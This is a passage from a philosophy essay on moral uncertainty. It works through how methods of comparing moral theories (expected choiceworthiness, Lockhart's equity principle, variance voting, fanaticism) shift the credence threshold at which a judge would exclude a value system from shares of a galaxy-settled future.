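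Theories can also share a rule that makes r unnecessary. Tarsney's David believes in absolute prohibitions, and thinks each one applies when the chance of violating it exceeds one-half. He is unsure whether a man who is about to kill ten people is an innocent threat, and whether killing innocent threats is permissible. He may kill the man unless it is more likely than not that both the man is an innocent threat and killing innocent threats is forbidden. Suppose the judge is certain of a similar prohibition on enabling torture. The judge has 0.7 credence that the Retributivists will build the prisons and, independently, 0.6 credence that their punishments amount to torture. The judge's credence in both is therefore 0.42, which is below one-half, so the prohibition does not apply.

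Tarsney concedes that families of comparable theories may be "few, small, and far between". Some versions of welfare and desert belong to one family, but a judge with credence in many versions will need some other way to compare the rest.

### A scale that does not depend on shared content

MacAskill and colleagues think comparisons between moral theories can be true even when the theories have nothing in common. They compare choiceworthiness with mass. On one view in metaphysics, each object has its own amount of mass, and these amounts explain why one object is heavier than another. Doubling every object's mass would therefore change the world, even though the ratios between their masses would stay the same. If options have amounts of choiceworthiness in the same way, two theories could rank every gamble alike and still differ, because everything matters twice as much on one of them. MacAskill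 and colleagues call the higher-stakes theory an amplified version of the other.

Sophie, for example, used to think that her family's welfare mattered more than strangers' because of her ties to them, and now thinks that everyone's matters equally. She might have decided that her ties add no value, or that she has equally valuable ties to everyone. The two views rank her options identically, but a stranger's death is worse on the second. If this is right, r is the ratio of two real quantities, the choiceworthiness the judge would lose by refusing the Retributivists if they are owed a share and what the judge would lose by granting their claim if they are not.

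The account explains what would make a value of r correct, but the judge still has to find that value. Each multiplier one might apply to the scores gives a separate desert theory, and MacAskill and colleagues would have the judge divide credence among these theories using the ordinary methods of ethics. Suppose the judge has 0.8 credence that the system is abhorrent and splits the remaining 0.2, the credence in desert, evenly between the original theory and a version five times as strong. The average loss from wrongful exclusion is then (60 + 300)/2 = 180, r is 6 and the threshold is 86%, so the judge should grant the tenth. If the original version instead gets nine-tenths of the desert credence, the average loss is 84, r is 2.8 and the threshold is 74%, so the judge should deny it.

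The book recommends narrowing the choice by changing one's beliefs as little as possible in response to a new argument. Someone who believes the welfare theory and then comes to take desert seriously has no reason to start valuing innocent people's welfare a million times more. This makes extreme multipliers implausible but does not settle whether the multiplier should be one or five. The account also assumes that moral properties exist, and the book accepts that theories based on a different view of choiceworthiness may remain incomparable.

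Sepielli proposed blame as the common measure. The judge would ask whether they would deserve more blame for wrongly refusing the Retributivists or for wrongly allowing the prisons. This is easier to picture than an abstract quantity, but how strongly people are inclined to blame depends partly on temperament. Under utilitarianism, how much we ought to blame someone also depends on the effects of blaming them, which may have little to do with how wrong the act was. MacAskill and colleagues prefer a version based on how much blame would be fitting, but they find no way to get numbers from it without relying on judgments about what to do under uncertainty.

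*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* favours giving up comparisons between theories. The judge would instead assign credences directly to how choiceworthy each option really is and take the average. But to have credences in a loss of 60 from refusal and a loss of 30 from the prisons, the judge must already have a scale that covers both.

### Working back from verdicts

Ross's method would supply the missing numbers by inferring comparisons from judgments about what to do. A judge who is convinced that exclusion becomes right at a credence of two-thirds can infer that r is 2.

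This is the circularity Hedden objected to. The ratio of 2 is derived from the judge's verdict, so putting it into the formula only gives two-thirds again and cannot justify that verdict. A rate inferred from ordinary criminal sentencing would be independent of the verdict on the galaxies, but it would help only if welfare and desert traded off at the same rate in both settings.

MacAskill and colleagues make a related objection, that the method "puts the cart before the horse". Kate has 20% credence in Peter Singer's view that she has strong duties to relieve extreme poverty, and 80% in common-sense views about how she may spend her money. Donating seems appropriate for her because the duties would be much weightier if Singer were right. Since this comparison explains why donating is appropriate, it cannot be made true by the judgment that donating is appropriate.

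Stefan Riedener, who also endorses Ross's idea, defends this order of explanation. On Riedener's constructivist account, there are no facts about how theories compare apart from facts about morally uncertain people. Comparisons are the outcome of ideal deliberation about what to do, under norms for forming beliefs such as a norm of conservatism. Quantities of choiceworthiness therefore don't have to exist independently. The judge's initial value for r could also change as deliberation brings the verdict on the Retributivists into line with verdicts on prisons, rival groups and much else. But two judges who deliberated faultlessly from different starting beliefs might reach different ratios without either having missed a fact about how the theories compare.

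### When one improbable theory sets the ratio

Even a good shared scale can give odd results. Someone might be almost certain of utilitarianism but have 0.0001% credence in a near-absolutist theory, on which one may lie only to save at least 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If a life has the same value on both theories, a lie is as bad on the near-absolutist theory as the loss of 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Multiplied by the person's credence of one in a million, that is equivalent to losing 10⁹⁴ lives. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, this person must refuse to tell a lie that would save everyone on Earth.

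A theory of this kind would dominate the cost ratio. Suppose that, on one theory, refusing any group a share is as bad as losing 10¹⁰⁰ lives, and that a point on the judge's scale is worth one life. If the judge moves 0.0001% of credence to this theory from the desert theory, the average loss from wrongful exclusion rises from 60 to 5 × 10⁹⁴, and r exceeds 10⁹³. No group would be bad enough to exclude. Now suppose the judge also gives half as much credence to an opposite theory, on which granting a share to the cruel is equally bad. Then r is 8 and the threshold is 89%, so the judge should grant the tenth. The two-to-one ratio of credence between the extreme theories determines this result, and the other 99.99985% of the judge's credence makes no difference.

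*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives a less extreme example. A firefighting robot can save one person in immediate danger or go to a room that has an even chance of containing four people. The utilitarian scores are −2 for helping the one and −1 for going to the other room, and the deontological scores are −1,000 and −10,000. With 99% credence in utilitarianism, the expected scores are −11.98 and −100.99, so the robot helps the one person, as the theory with 1% credence recommends. Szabo and colleagues prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is maximally fanatical on their definition, and they regard this as a reason to replace it. One of their alternatives ranks options by their credence-weighted median score, which no low-credence theory can control. But with two theories, the median is always the score from the one with more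 than half the credence, so the judge's threshold would again be Gracely's one-half.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that high stakes ought to count. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists did the calculations, that possibility outweighed everything else about the test. It would have been absurd to conclude that destroying the planet would not be so bad after all. Similarly, someone unsure whether future people matter may find that an expected 10 to 20 trillion of them outweigh the seven billion people alive now, even with a low credence that future people matter. Giving every theory an equal say would ignore this information about the stakes. They treat the worry about tiny probabilities of enormous value as a problem for decision theory in general, and the Stanford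 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* also lists it among the difficulties for expected utility theory.

The reply is convincing when it is clear how much is at stake, as it was for Teller's contemporaries, who could weigh the loss of the planet against the benefits of the test with a single value function. The near-absolutist theory has enormous stakes only because we assumed that saving a life has the same value on both theories. MacAskill and colleagues, discussing an absolute ban on lying, point out that one could instead assume that a lie is equally bad on both. Saving a life would then have almost no value on the near-absolutist theory, and its believer's objection to lying would carry no more weight than a utilitarian's.

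They suggest dividing one's credence between the two anchors. Suppose that on utilitarianism a lie is a hundredth as bad as a death. If a lie is also as bad on utilitarianism as on the near-absolutist theory, where its disvalue is 10¹⁰⁰, each life must be worth 10¹⁰². A credence of just over one in a billion in this version of utilitarianism is then enough to justify lying to save ten people. The verdict is now sensible, but it comes from a theory that is even less probable than the near-absolutist one and has even higher stakes.

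## What ratio results if theories are equalised within a single choice?

A theory with a credence of one in a million can control r only if its losses can be enormous. Ted Lockhart's Principle of Equity among Moral Theories (*Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, 2000) prevents this by counting the best available option in any one situation as equally right on every theory, and the worst as equally wrong. If a theory rates all the options the same, they all count as fully right on it, and it has no effect on the choice.

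MacAskill and colleagues compare this to range voting, in which each voter gives every candidate a score from, say, 0 to 10 and the highest total wins. In their example, someone gives equal credence to two theories. Options A, B and C score 10, 9 and 0 on one theory, and 0, 90 and 100 on the other. Without rescaling, C has the highest average, at 50 against 49.5 for B. Lockhart's principle divides the larger scores by ten, so B wins with an average of 9, against 5 for each of the others. This seems sensible, because B is nearly the best option on both theories.

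Lockhart also defends the principle by analogy with voting. Elections count all qualified voters equally "regardless of any actual differences in preference intensity among the voters", and Lockhart thinks that treating theories the same way avoids giving any type of theory an unfair advantage. Andrew Sepielli replies that fairness is owed to people, not to theories, so letting a theory lose is not unfair to it. MacAskill and colleagues agree that we cannot learn how theories really compare by appealing to fairness. They find equal influence more plausible as a way to decide between theories that cannot be compared at all.

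### With two options the ratio is always 1

Lockhart's principle is a narrow normalisation, meaning that it puts theories on one scale using only the options in the choice at hand. It equalises the range of each theory's scores, which is the gap between the best and the worst. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) also consider equalising the variance (the average squared distance from the mean score) or the mean difference between pairs of options.

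If the only options are to include or exclude a value system, all of these methods give the same cost ratio. Let L be the difference between a theory's scores for the two options, which is the loss from making the wrong decision according to that theory.

- The range is L.
- Each score is L/2 from the mean, so the variance is L²/4 and its square root, the standard deviation, is L/2.
- There is only one pair of options, so the mean difference is L.

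Whichever quantity the judge equalises, the new unit for each theory is a fixed multiple of its own L. If the unit is L itself, every loss becomes L/L = 1. The average loss is then 1 across the theories that favour inclusion and 1 across those that favour exclusion, so

r = 1/1 = 1 and p* = 1/2.

Theories that are indifferent between the two options drop out, and p becomes the share of the remaining credence that favours exclusion.

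In the original galaxy table, narrow normalisation lowers r from 2 to 1 and the threshold from 67% to 50%. If the Retributivists gave up their prisons and planned only to detain each wrongdoer for a day, the loss on the welfare theory would fall from 30 points to 0.03, but the threshold would still be 50%. The judge wanted to use r to compare the sizes of the two losses, but these methods calculate r by setting the losses equal.

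The threshold is the same as Gracely's, but with more than two theories, narrow normalisation adds up the credence on each side instead of following the single most credible theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this rule, which chooses the option most likely to be right, "My Favorite Option". It objects that the rule can recommend an act that is probably slightly better than the alternative but has a substantial chance of being catastrophically worse. For example, someone with 49% credence that an animal species has moral standing would have to inflict massive harm on its members for a tiny human benefit under this rule.

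### Does it matter that the stakes are lost?

In *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, Sepielli (2006) objected that the principle treats theories equally even when they have different amounts at stake. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of lying, which may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian. MacAskill and colleagues answer that if two theories are incomparable, there is no fact about which has more at stake, so the method has not misrepresented anything.

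This answer deals with comparisons between theories, but narrow methods also ignore comparisons within a theory. On the welfare theory alone, a loss of 30 points is a thousand times as large as a loss of 0.03, and this comparison requires no exchange rate. Lockhart's principle ignores such comparisons because it considers each choice in isolation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, it can therefore recommend a series of choices that is worse than some alternative on every theory the person finds at all credible. Tarsney counts this among the principle's "fatal drawbacks".

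An invented case shows how this could happen with exclusion. A judge divides credence equally among three theories and rules separately on the claims of three groups. Excluding any one group is 1 point better on two of the theories and 3 points worse on the other, which is a different theory for each group. In each ruling, theories holding two-thirds of the judge's credence rank exclusion higher, so the judge excludes all three groups. If the points add up across rulings, this is 1 point worse on every theory than including everyone (1 + 1 − 3 = −1). If the judge had chosen among all the combinations at once, no narrow method could have recommended excluding all three, because including everyone is better on every theory and so has a higher weighted total.

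### Adding a third option

A judge might hope to account for the stakes again by considering more options. Suppose the Retributivists could also receive more than a tenth, and the two theories have the following simplified scores.

| | Exclude | Grant a tenth | Grant a larger share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert theory | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Welfare theory | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

When the larger share is not an option, both ranges are 1 and r is 1. When it is added, excluding the Retributivists instead of granting the tenth loses 1/4 of the range on the desert theory, and granting the tenth instead of excluding them loses 1/2 of the range on the welfare theory. So r = (1/4)/(1/2) = 0.5, and the credence in the welfare theory above which exclusion is preferred to the tenth falls to 33%. A judge with 0.4 credence in the welfare theory therefore switches from preferring the tenth to preferring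 exclusion, although neither theory's evaluation of those two options has changed.

In this example the larger share can be the best option. At a credence of 0.4 in the welfare theory, its expected score is 0.6, compared with 0.4 for exclusion and 0.35 for the tenth. But an option that nobody would choose can also move the threshold. Suppose the third option is instead to exclude the Retributivists and confiscate everything they already own, which scores −3 on the desert theory and 0.5 on the welfare theory. This is worse than simple exclusion on both theories, but it widens the desert theory's range to 4 and leaves the welfare theory's at 1, so r is 0.25 and the threshold is 20%.

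The Retributivists could push the threshold the other way by proposing prisons so cruel that the plan scores −9 on the welfare theory and 0.5 on the desert theory. Both theories rank this plan below granting the ordinary tenth, but with it among the options, the welfare theory's range is 10 and the desert theory's is 1. This makes r equal to 10 and raises the threshold to 91%, so the Retributivists' original request becomes much harder to refuse.

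MacAskill and colleagues dismiss a related worry about tactical voting because theories are not agents and cannot conceal their rankings. But the groups competing for the galaxies are agents, and any group that can add options can influence the result without misreporting anything.

### Recommendations that go in a circle

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every narrow method of this kind can recommend one option over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. Their proof uses three theories with credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The table applies their numbers to the galaxies, with a conditional grant that forbids the prisons.

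| | Credence | Exclude | Full grant | Conditional grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed theory | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Welfare theory | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Desert theory | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Under the mixed theory, both the group's claim to a share and the prisoners' welfare matter. This version of the desert theory ranks the conditional grant last because it implies that paying people to leave grave wrongs unpunished is worse than giving them nothing.

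With only two options available, a narrow method can use nothing about a theory except which of the two it favours, so the side with more credence wins:

- The full grant beats exclusion, because the mixed and desert theories favour it and have a combined credence of 0.7.
- The conditional grant beats the full grant, because the mixed and welfare theories favour it and also have a combined credence of 0.7.
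- Exclusion beats the conditional grant, because the welfare and desert theories favour it and have a combined credence of 0.6.

So the judge would admit the Retributivists with their prisons but exclude them if they agreed to do without prisons. If all three options are available, the conditional grant wins with an expected score of 1.1, against 1.0 for the full grant and 0.9 for exclusion. Removing the full grant changes the decision from a conditional grant to exclusion. This violates contraction consistency, the principle that removing a losing option should not change the winner.

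Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take the cycle as a reason to reject narrow methods, though not necessarily a decisive one. MacAskill and colleagues are less troubled by it. A common argument against cyclical preferences is that they expose a person to a money pump, a series of individually attractive trades that leaves the person worse off than at the start. MacAskill and colleagues cite Arif Ahmed's argument that people whose preferences cycle only across different choices are not vulnerable to this. Even if Ahmed is right, the judge still has no stable answer to whether the Retributivists should be excluded, because the answer depends on which alternative exclusion is compared with.

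### Why equalise the range?

Amartya Sen and Sepielli both object that choosing the range as the quantity to equalise is arbitrary. Sen discussed a rule for comparing people's preferences that scores everyone's worst option 0 and best option 1. He pointed out that one could just as fairly score the worst option 0 and make all the scores add up to 1. For a fixed number of options, this equalises the gap between the mean and the worst score. Sepielli asks why one should not equalise the gap between the best score and the mean. Lockhart's comparison with voting does not answer this objection, because it supports treating theories equally but does not settle which quantity has to be equal.

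In the example with the larger share, these choices give different thresholds for preferring exclusion to the tenth.

| Quantity equalised | r | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.50 | 33% |
| Mean difference between pairs | 0.50 | 33% |
| Variance | 0.48 | 32% |
| Best score minus mean | 0.43 | 30% |
| Mean minus worst score | 0.60 | 38% |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues deny that the choice of which quantity to equalise has to be arbitrary, and argue that equalising variance does most to give equally credible theories equal influence. In these examples, though, the choice of quantity matters less than the choice of options, since changing the quantity moves the threshold between 30% and 38%, while changing the third option moves it between 20% and 91%. With only two options, the choice of quantity makes no difference.

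### The case for a usable method

The main attraction of narrow methods is that people can use them, and MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer them for this reason. A judge can survey the options in a particular choice, at least roughly, but normalising across all possible choices requires knowing where an option stands among everything anyone could ever do. The paper on statistical methods, which MacAskill and Ord also wrote, with a third author, takes the opposite side. It accepts that narrow methods are easier to use but looks for a standard of what makes a decision correct, which need not be a procedure anyone could follow.

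Narrow methods are very easy to use for a choice between exclusion and inclusion because they ignore how much is at stake. The judge needs only a credence in each theory and the option it ranks higher, so the methods work even for theories that rank options without measuring the gaps between them.

With more options, the judge also has to decide which ones to list, since there is no fixed set of ways to divide the galaxies. Suppose that on the desert theory the value of a grant is proportional to its size, and on the welfare theory a tenth of the galaxies would let the Retributivists do nine-tenths of the harm they could do with all of them. If the largest share listed is a tenth, r is 1 under Lockhart's principle. If the list includes every share up to the whole, denying the tenth loses 1/10 of the range on the desert theory and granting it loses 9/10 on the welfare theory. That makes r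 1/9 and the threshold 10%, even if nobody has asked for more than a tenth.

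## Does variance voting across all choices fix the ratio?

The threshold moved so easily in these examples because each theory's unit depended on the options listed. Broad normalisation takes the unit from all the choices a person might face, so it stays the same from one choice to the next. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* recommends using it to equalise variance, a method called variance voting. The judge would proceed as follows:

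1. Give every option one might ever face a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. For each theory, find the mean and the standard deviation, σ, of its scores over all those options.
3. Subtract the mean from each score and divide by σ.
4. Choose the available option with the highest expected choiceworthiness on the new scores.

Step 3 produces what statisticians call z-scores, which they use to compare quantities measured in unrelated units. The means cancel when one compares two options, so only the standard deviations affect the cost ratio. If d₁ is the loss from wrongful exclusion on the desert theory and d₂ is the loss from wrongful inclusion on the welfare theory, then

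r = (d₁/σ₁) / (d₂/σ₂).

In the original table, d₁ was 60 and d₂ was 30. Suppose the standard deviation of scores over all possible options is 200 for the desert theory and 40 for the welfare theory. Dividing each difference by its theory's standard deviation gives r = (60/200)/(30/40) = 0.3/0.75 = 0.4, and the threshold is 29%. Multiplying every desert score by five raises d₁ to 300 and the desert theory's standard deviation to 1,000, but their ratio is still 0.3, so the rescaling that left r undefined no longer affects it.

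The size of the losses also matters again. If the Retributivists planned only one-day detentions, a loss of 0.03 points on the welfare theory, and the desert loss stayed the same, r would be 400 and the threshold 99.8%. Recommendations cannot go in a circle, because the same exchange rate applies to every pair of options. The Retributivists also cannot make their request harder to refuse by proposing a plan for crueller prisons, because that plan already had its weight before they proposed it.

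But a fixed exchange rate has a disadvantage, which MacAskill illustrates with average and total utilitarianism. Suppose one can create N people with 100 units of wellbeing each, 10N people with 99 each, or 1,000N people with 1 each. The middle option is 99% as good as the best one on both theories, so it seems a natural compromise for someone with equal credence in each. If a unit of average wellbeing is worth M units of total wellbeing, the middle option is best only when M is between about N/10 and 890N. M must therefore be below 890 when N is 1 and above 1,020 when N is 10,000, so no single rate favors the middle option in both cases. (MacAskill compares N = 1 with N = 1,000, but an arithmetical slip hides the fact that some rates favor the middle option in both of those cases.) Under Lockhart's principle, which sets a new rate for each choice, the middle option is best whatever N is.

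### A 1% credence in an absolutist theory

Lockhart's principle also has a broad version, which equalises the range of each theory's scores across all choices. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject it because of cases like this one. A woman has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which total value can't rise above that of ten billion happy lives or fall below that of ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying.

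Suppose the family has four members and each life saved counts as one unit. On the utilitarian theory, saving them is worth 4 units out of a range of 20 billion, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the range. On the absolutist theory, lying loses the whole range, because that theory gives every option one of two values. Even a credence of 0.000001% in the absolutist theory would be enough to rule out the lie, and that theory would also determine almost every other decision she faced.

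Equalising variance reduces the absolutist theory's influence because a theory that puts its options at two extremes has a larger standard deviation, relative to its range, than one that puts most options near the middle. The size of this effect depends on how rare the extremes are on the utilitarian theory. Suppose the absolutist theory forbids half of all options, so that the gap between its two levels is two standard deviations. The lie then counts for 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. Saving the family counts for 0.99 × 4/σ, where σ is the utilitarian theory's standard deviation in lives, and this is larger only if σ is below 198. If options at the utilitarian limits have a combined weight of q, they alone make σ equal to √q × 10 billion, so the woman may lie only if q is below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe such options as unlikely, which is a much weaker condition.

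The alternatives that Sen and Sepielli mentioned, which use the gap between the mean and the worst or best score, fail a simpler test because they weight mirror-image theories differently. Suppose one theory scores nine options at 0 and a tenth at −10, and another scores nine at 0 and a tenth at 10. It is hard to see why a point should count for more on either theory. But the gap between the best score and the mean is 1 on the first theory and 9 on the second, so equalising that gap makes a point on the first count for nine times as much. Using the gap between the mean and the worst score reverses the bias. The standard deviation is 3 on both theories, so variance voting treats them alike. This matters for exclusion because some theories focus mainly on preventing atrocities and others on achieving great goods.

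### Two arguments from equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues base their general case for variance on a principle of equal say, under which theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions. The principle is meant to keep the method neutral about which theory is correct. Whichever theory someone is very confident in, they should not usually have to do things that are terrible according to it. Deriving a method from the principle requires choosing how to measure influence.

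One argument measures a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest uniform theory, which gives every option the same score and so never affects a decision. With two options, each theory is a point on a graph whose coordinates are its two scores, and the uniform theories form a diagonal line. A theory that scores the options −4 and 1 is closest to the uniform theory that scores both −1.5, at a distance of √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5. A theory that scores them 3 and 4 is only about 0.7 from the line, so its scores would have to be multiplied by five to give it as much influence as the first.

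With n options, the nearest uniform theory gives every option the original theory's mean score, m. The distance to it is √Σ(xᵢ − m)², where xᵢ is the score of option i. This equals σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, so making the distances equal across theories also makes their variances equal. The argument assumes finitely many options with equal weights.

It also assumes ordinary straight-line distance. If distance is instead the sum of the differences along each axis, the nearest uniform theory uses the median, and equal say requires equalising the average distance from the median. If distance is the largest difference along any axis, the nearest uniform theory uses the midpoint, and equal say requires equalising the range, which is the method the absolutist example was supposed to rule out. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour straight-line distance because it alone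 treats all directions in the space equally, but they concede that this is not decisive.

The other argument adapts the idea of voting power, which is the chance that a person's vote decides an election when all combinations of the others' votes are equally likely. Theories have credences rather than votes, so the argument replaces the vote with a tiny increase in a theory's credence. The chance that this increase reverses the ranking of two options is proportional to the gap between their scores on that theory. If influence is the chance of changing the decision, theories therefore have equal say when the mean gap between pairs of options is the same for each theory.

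Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think influence should also reflect how much the change matters. Under utilitarianism, deciding whether someone suffers a pinprick matters much less than deciding whether a million people die. The chance of reversing a ranking is proportional to the gap in value between the two options, and the gain from reversing it equals that gap, so the chance multiplied by the gain is proportional to the gap squared. The average squared gap between two options drawn at random is twice the variance, which is why this version of the argument favours variance. The argument requires the gain to be measured on the same scale used to make the decision.

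The proof relies on further assumptions about the judge's initial ignorance:

- The combined scores of the other theories vary smoothly, without clustering at ties.
- The expected effects of adding credence stay finite when averaged over all choices.
- Relabelling the options makes no difference to the probabilities.
- Essentially no combination of scores is ruled out in advance.
- The chance that an option appears in a choice does not depend on which other options appear.

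The last assumption is false for exclusion, because a judge can deny the Retributivists a tenth only when the judge could also grant it. Without that assumption, the same derivation would weight each pair of options by how often they appear together. The gap between denying and granting would then count for more than it does in the formula.

Variance is the only quantity that both arguments can support, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is the best one to equalise. But neither argument limits a theory's influence on a particular issue. For example, the only wrong in one version of the claims theory might be to refuse a group its share. If the options that refuse a share have a combined weight of one in 10,000, the loss from refusal is about 100 standard deviations. The welfare loss from the prisons was 0.75 standard deviations, so r is about 133 and the threshold is 99.3%.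 A judge with 1% credence in this theory and 99% in the welfare theory would have to admit the Retributivists.

A defender of equal say could answer that the claims theory influences no other decisions, so its whole share of influence falls on this one. That may be fair over a lifetime of decisions, but it is little help to a judge whose main task is to decide whom to exclude. Variance voting across all choices stops the absolutist theory from controlling almost every decision, but it lets a single-issue theory control the decision on that issue.

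### Weighting the options

A standard deviation depends on how much weight each option has. MacAskill and colleagues show that giving every option equal weight does not work. In their example, two theories score four options 18, 16, 6 and 0, and 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both have a variance of 54. If the last option is split into two morally identical ones, such as flicking a switch to the left or to the right, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2. The exchange rate changes even though the split makes no moral difference. A measure solves this by assigning each option a size. Splitting an option then divides its weight, so both variances stay at 54. A measure also lets variance voting handle many theories on which value has no upper or lower limit, provided that extreme values are rare enough.

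The weights can make a large difference. Suppose the only options anyone could face are the three from the simplified example: excluding the Retributivists, granting them a tenth, and granting them a larger share. Choosing wrongly between exclusion and a tenth loses 1 point on either theory, so r is σ₂/σ₁.

| Weights: exclude, tenth, larger share | σ₁ (desert) | σ₂ (welfare) | r | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
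| 0.05, 0.475, 0.475 | 1.56 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 27% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.70 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 32% |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 36% |
| 0.495, 0.495, 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 46% |

As the weight of the larger share approaches zero, the threshold approaches 50%, which is the result for a choice between two options. A judge with 0.4 credence in the welfare theory would favour exclusion over the tenth in the first three rows and the reverse in the last. In this small example, the threshold stays between 25% and 50% whatever the weights, because r² is a weighted average of the squared ratios of the welfare gap to the desert gap for the three pairs of options. Those squared ratios are 1, 1/4 and 1/9, so r is between 1/3 and 1. The ratios could vary far more if the options included everything anyone could do.

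Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take the weights from the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the credences the person would start from before having any evidence. If the weights came from present credences instead, the exchange rate would change as the person learned things. For example, if a judge began with the weights in the third row and then learned that nobody would ever offer the larger share, the threshold would rise from 36% to 50%, although nothing about the tenth had changed. Taking the recommended option could even change the rate in a way that made that option look wrong afterwards.

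A fundamental prior avoids these problems but is hard to discover or justify. Some philosophers of probability think reason constrains which priors are acceptable, while others treat a person's prior as simply a psychological fact. If the second group is right, two judges could agree about every moral theory, every credence and every fact about the Retributivists, and still have thresholds of 32% and 46% because they started from different priors. An assembly would have to choose a single prior for all its members. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that groups already face this difficulty whenever their members disagree about probabilities.

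One can pool all the options and calculate their variance, or calculate the variance within each choice and average the results. Suppose half of all choices are between exclusion and the tenth, and half are between the tenth and the larger share. Pooling gives a threshold of 32%, and averaging gives 31%.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, had to settle this question when they applied variance voting to software that learns by trial and error. They averaged the variance within each choice over the situations the software would encounter while following its own policy. In one test, software that could divert a runaway trolley could also cause a catastrophe, which neither of its two moral theories favoured. Adding this option often changed the decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, because it increased the variance of the utilitarian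 scores more than that of the deontological ones. An option nobody would choose can therefore change the result even when the weights depend on the situations one actually meets.

### Report, correction or substitute

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three possible aims for a method like this: to report how theories really compare, to correct that comparison for decision-making, or to provide a substitute where no comparison exists. They do not choose one, and the meaning of r depends on which is right.

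If variance voting measures how theories compare, an r of 0.4 means that excluding the Retributivists when the desert theory is true is 0.4 times as bad as including them when the welfare theory is true. MacAskill and colleagues argue against this interpretation. One of their reasons comes from the two utilitarian theories that agree completely about the value of humans but disagree about whether animals count. If we give equal weight to an empty world, the world of 100 humans and the world with 800 animals added, and then equalise the variance, a human life is worth only about a fifth as much on the theory that includes animals as on the other. For the Herders, who wanted to farm animals in misery, this would raise r from 1/4 to about 1.15 and the threshold from 20% to 53%.

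Their example of Meursault raises a different problem. He stops believing that art has value, then that other people's interests do, and finally that his own happiness does. He would naturally think that less and less is at stake. But if equal variance were the right way to compare his successive views, each loss would make his remaining values more important, until he lost the last one and nothing mattered. Similarly, if the judge came to think that every consideration in the desert theory mattered half as much as before, d₁ and σ₁ would both halve and r would not change. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say has any bearing on how the theories really compare.

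If variance voting is a correction, the judge may know the true ratio and still decline to use it. Similarly, a "utility monster" has preferences so strong that it would get its way whenever we added up everyone's preferences. We might scale its preferences down before adding them, while still accepting that they are that strong. Variance voting would limit the influence of theories on which almost every decision has enormous stakes in the same way.

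This protection has a drawback in the Herders' case. With 0.4 credence that animals count, the expected loss is 6 points from exclusion and 16 from inclusion, on a scale the judge has good reason to accept. Under the corrected threshold of 53%, the judge would still include the Herders. Here r measures how much influence each theory is allowed, and the threshold no longer marks the point at which exclusion has the lower expected loss.

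MacAskill and colleagues use variance voting only as a substitute when theories cannot be compared. Suppose the judge can compare the welfare theory with a theory that values both welfare and desert, but cannot compare either with one that values desert alone. MacAskill and colleagues would keep the first two on their common scale, find the variance of their combined scores, and make it equal to the variance of the third theory's scores. Adjusting all three separately would lose the comparison between the first two.

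If variance voting is only a substitute, r is the rate at which the judge trades off theories that have no common measure. There is then no fact about which error is more serious, so an r of 0.4 does not imply that wrongful exclusion is the less serious one. A judge with 30% credence that the Retributivists' system is abhorrent would exclude it, because the threshold is 29%. The judge could defend the decision as the result of a fair procedure, but could not tell the Retributivists that admitting their system would have had the higher expected cost.

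## How far does the choice of scale move the exclusion threshold?

Changing only the scale, while keeping the theories, credences and options the same, shows how much depends on the method of comparison. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill do this in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a Forethought essay on how hard it would be to reach a near-ideal future. They imagine someone who gives equal credence to three utilitarian views. The first, the unbounded view, puts no limit on how good or bad the world can be. The second limits only how good it can be, so good futures barely improve beyond a certain size, while bad ones can get worse without end. The third limits both.

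| | Unbounded | Bounded only above | Bounded above and below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −10,000 | −1 |

The scale sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, at 1. A future that scores 0.8 is as good as an 80% chance of the best feasible future and a 20% chance of extinction. In common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people at any time live free and happy lives with very little suffering. It scores almost nothing on the unbounded view because it leaves nearly all of the 20 billion reachable galaxies unused. Moorhouse (2026), in *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, warns against picturing such a future as barren, since the good in it could still far exceed everything people have enjoyed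 so far. The 0.0001 and the −10,000 stand for a very small number and a very large negative one.

### One choice on several scales

The person must choose between two risky options. The safety-focused option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia (a near-best future) and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

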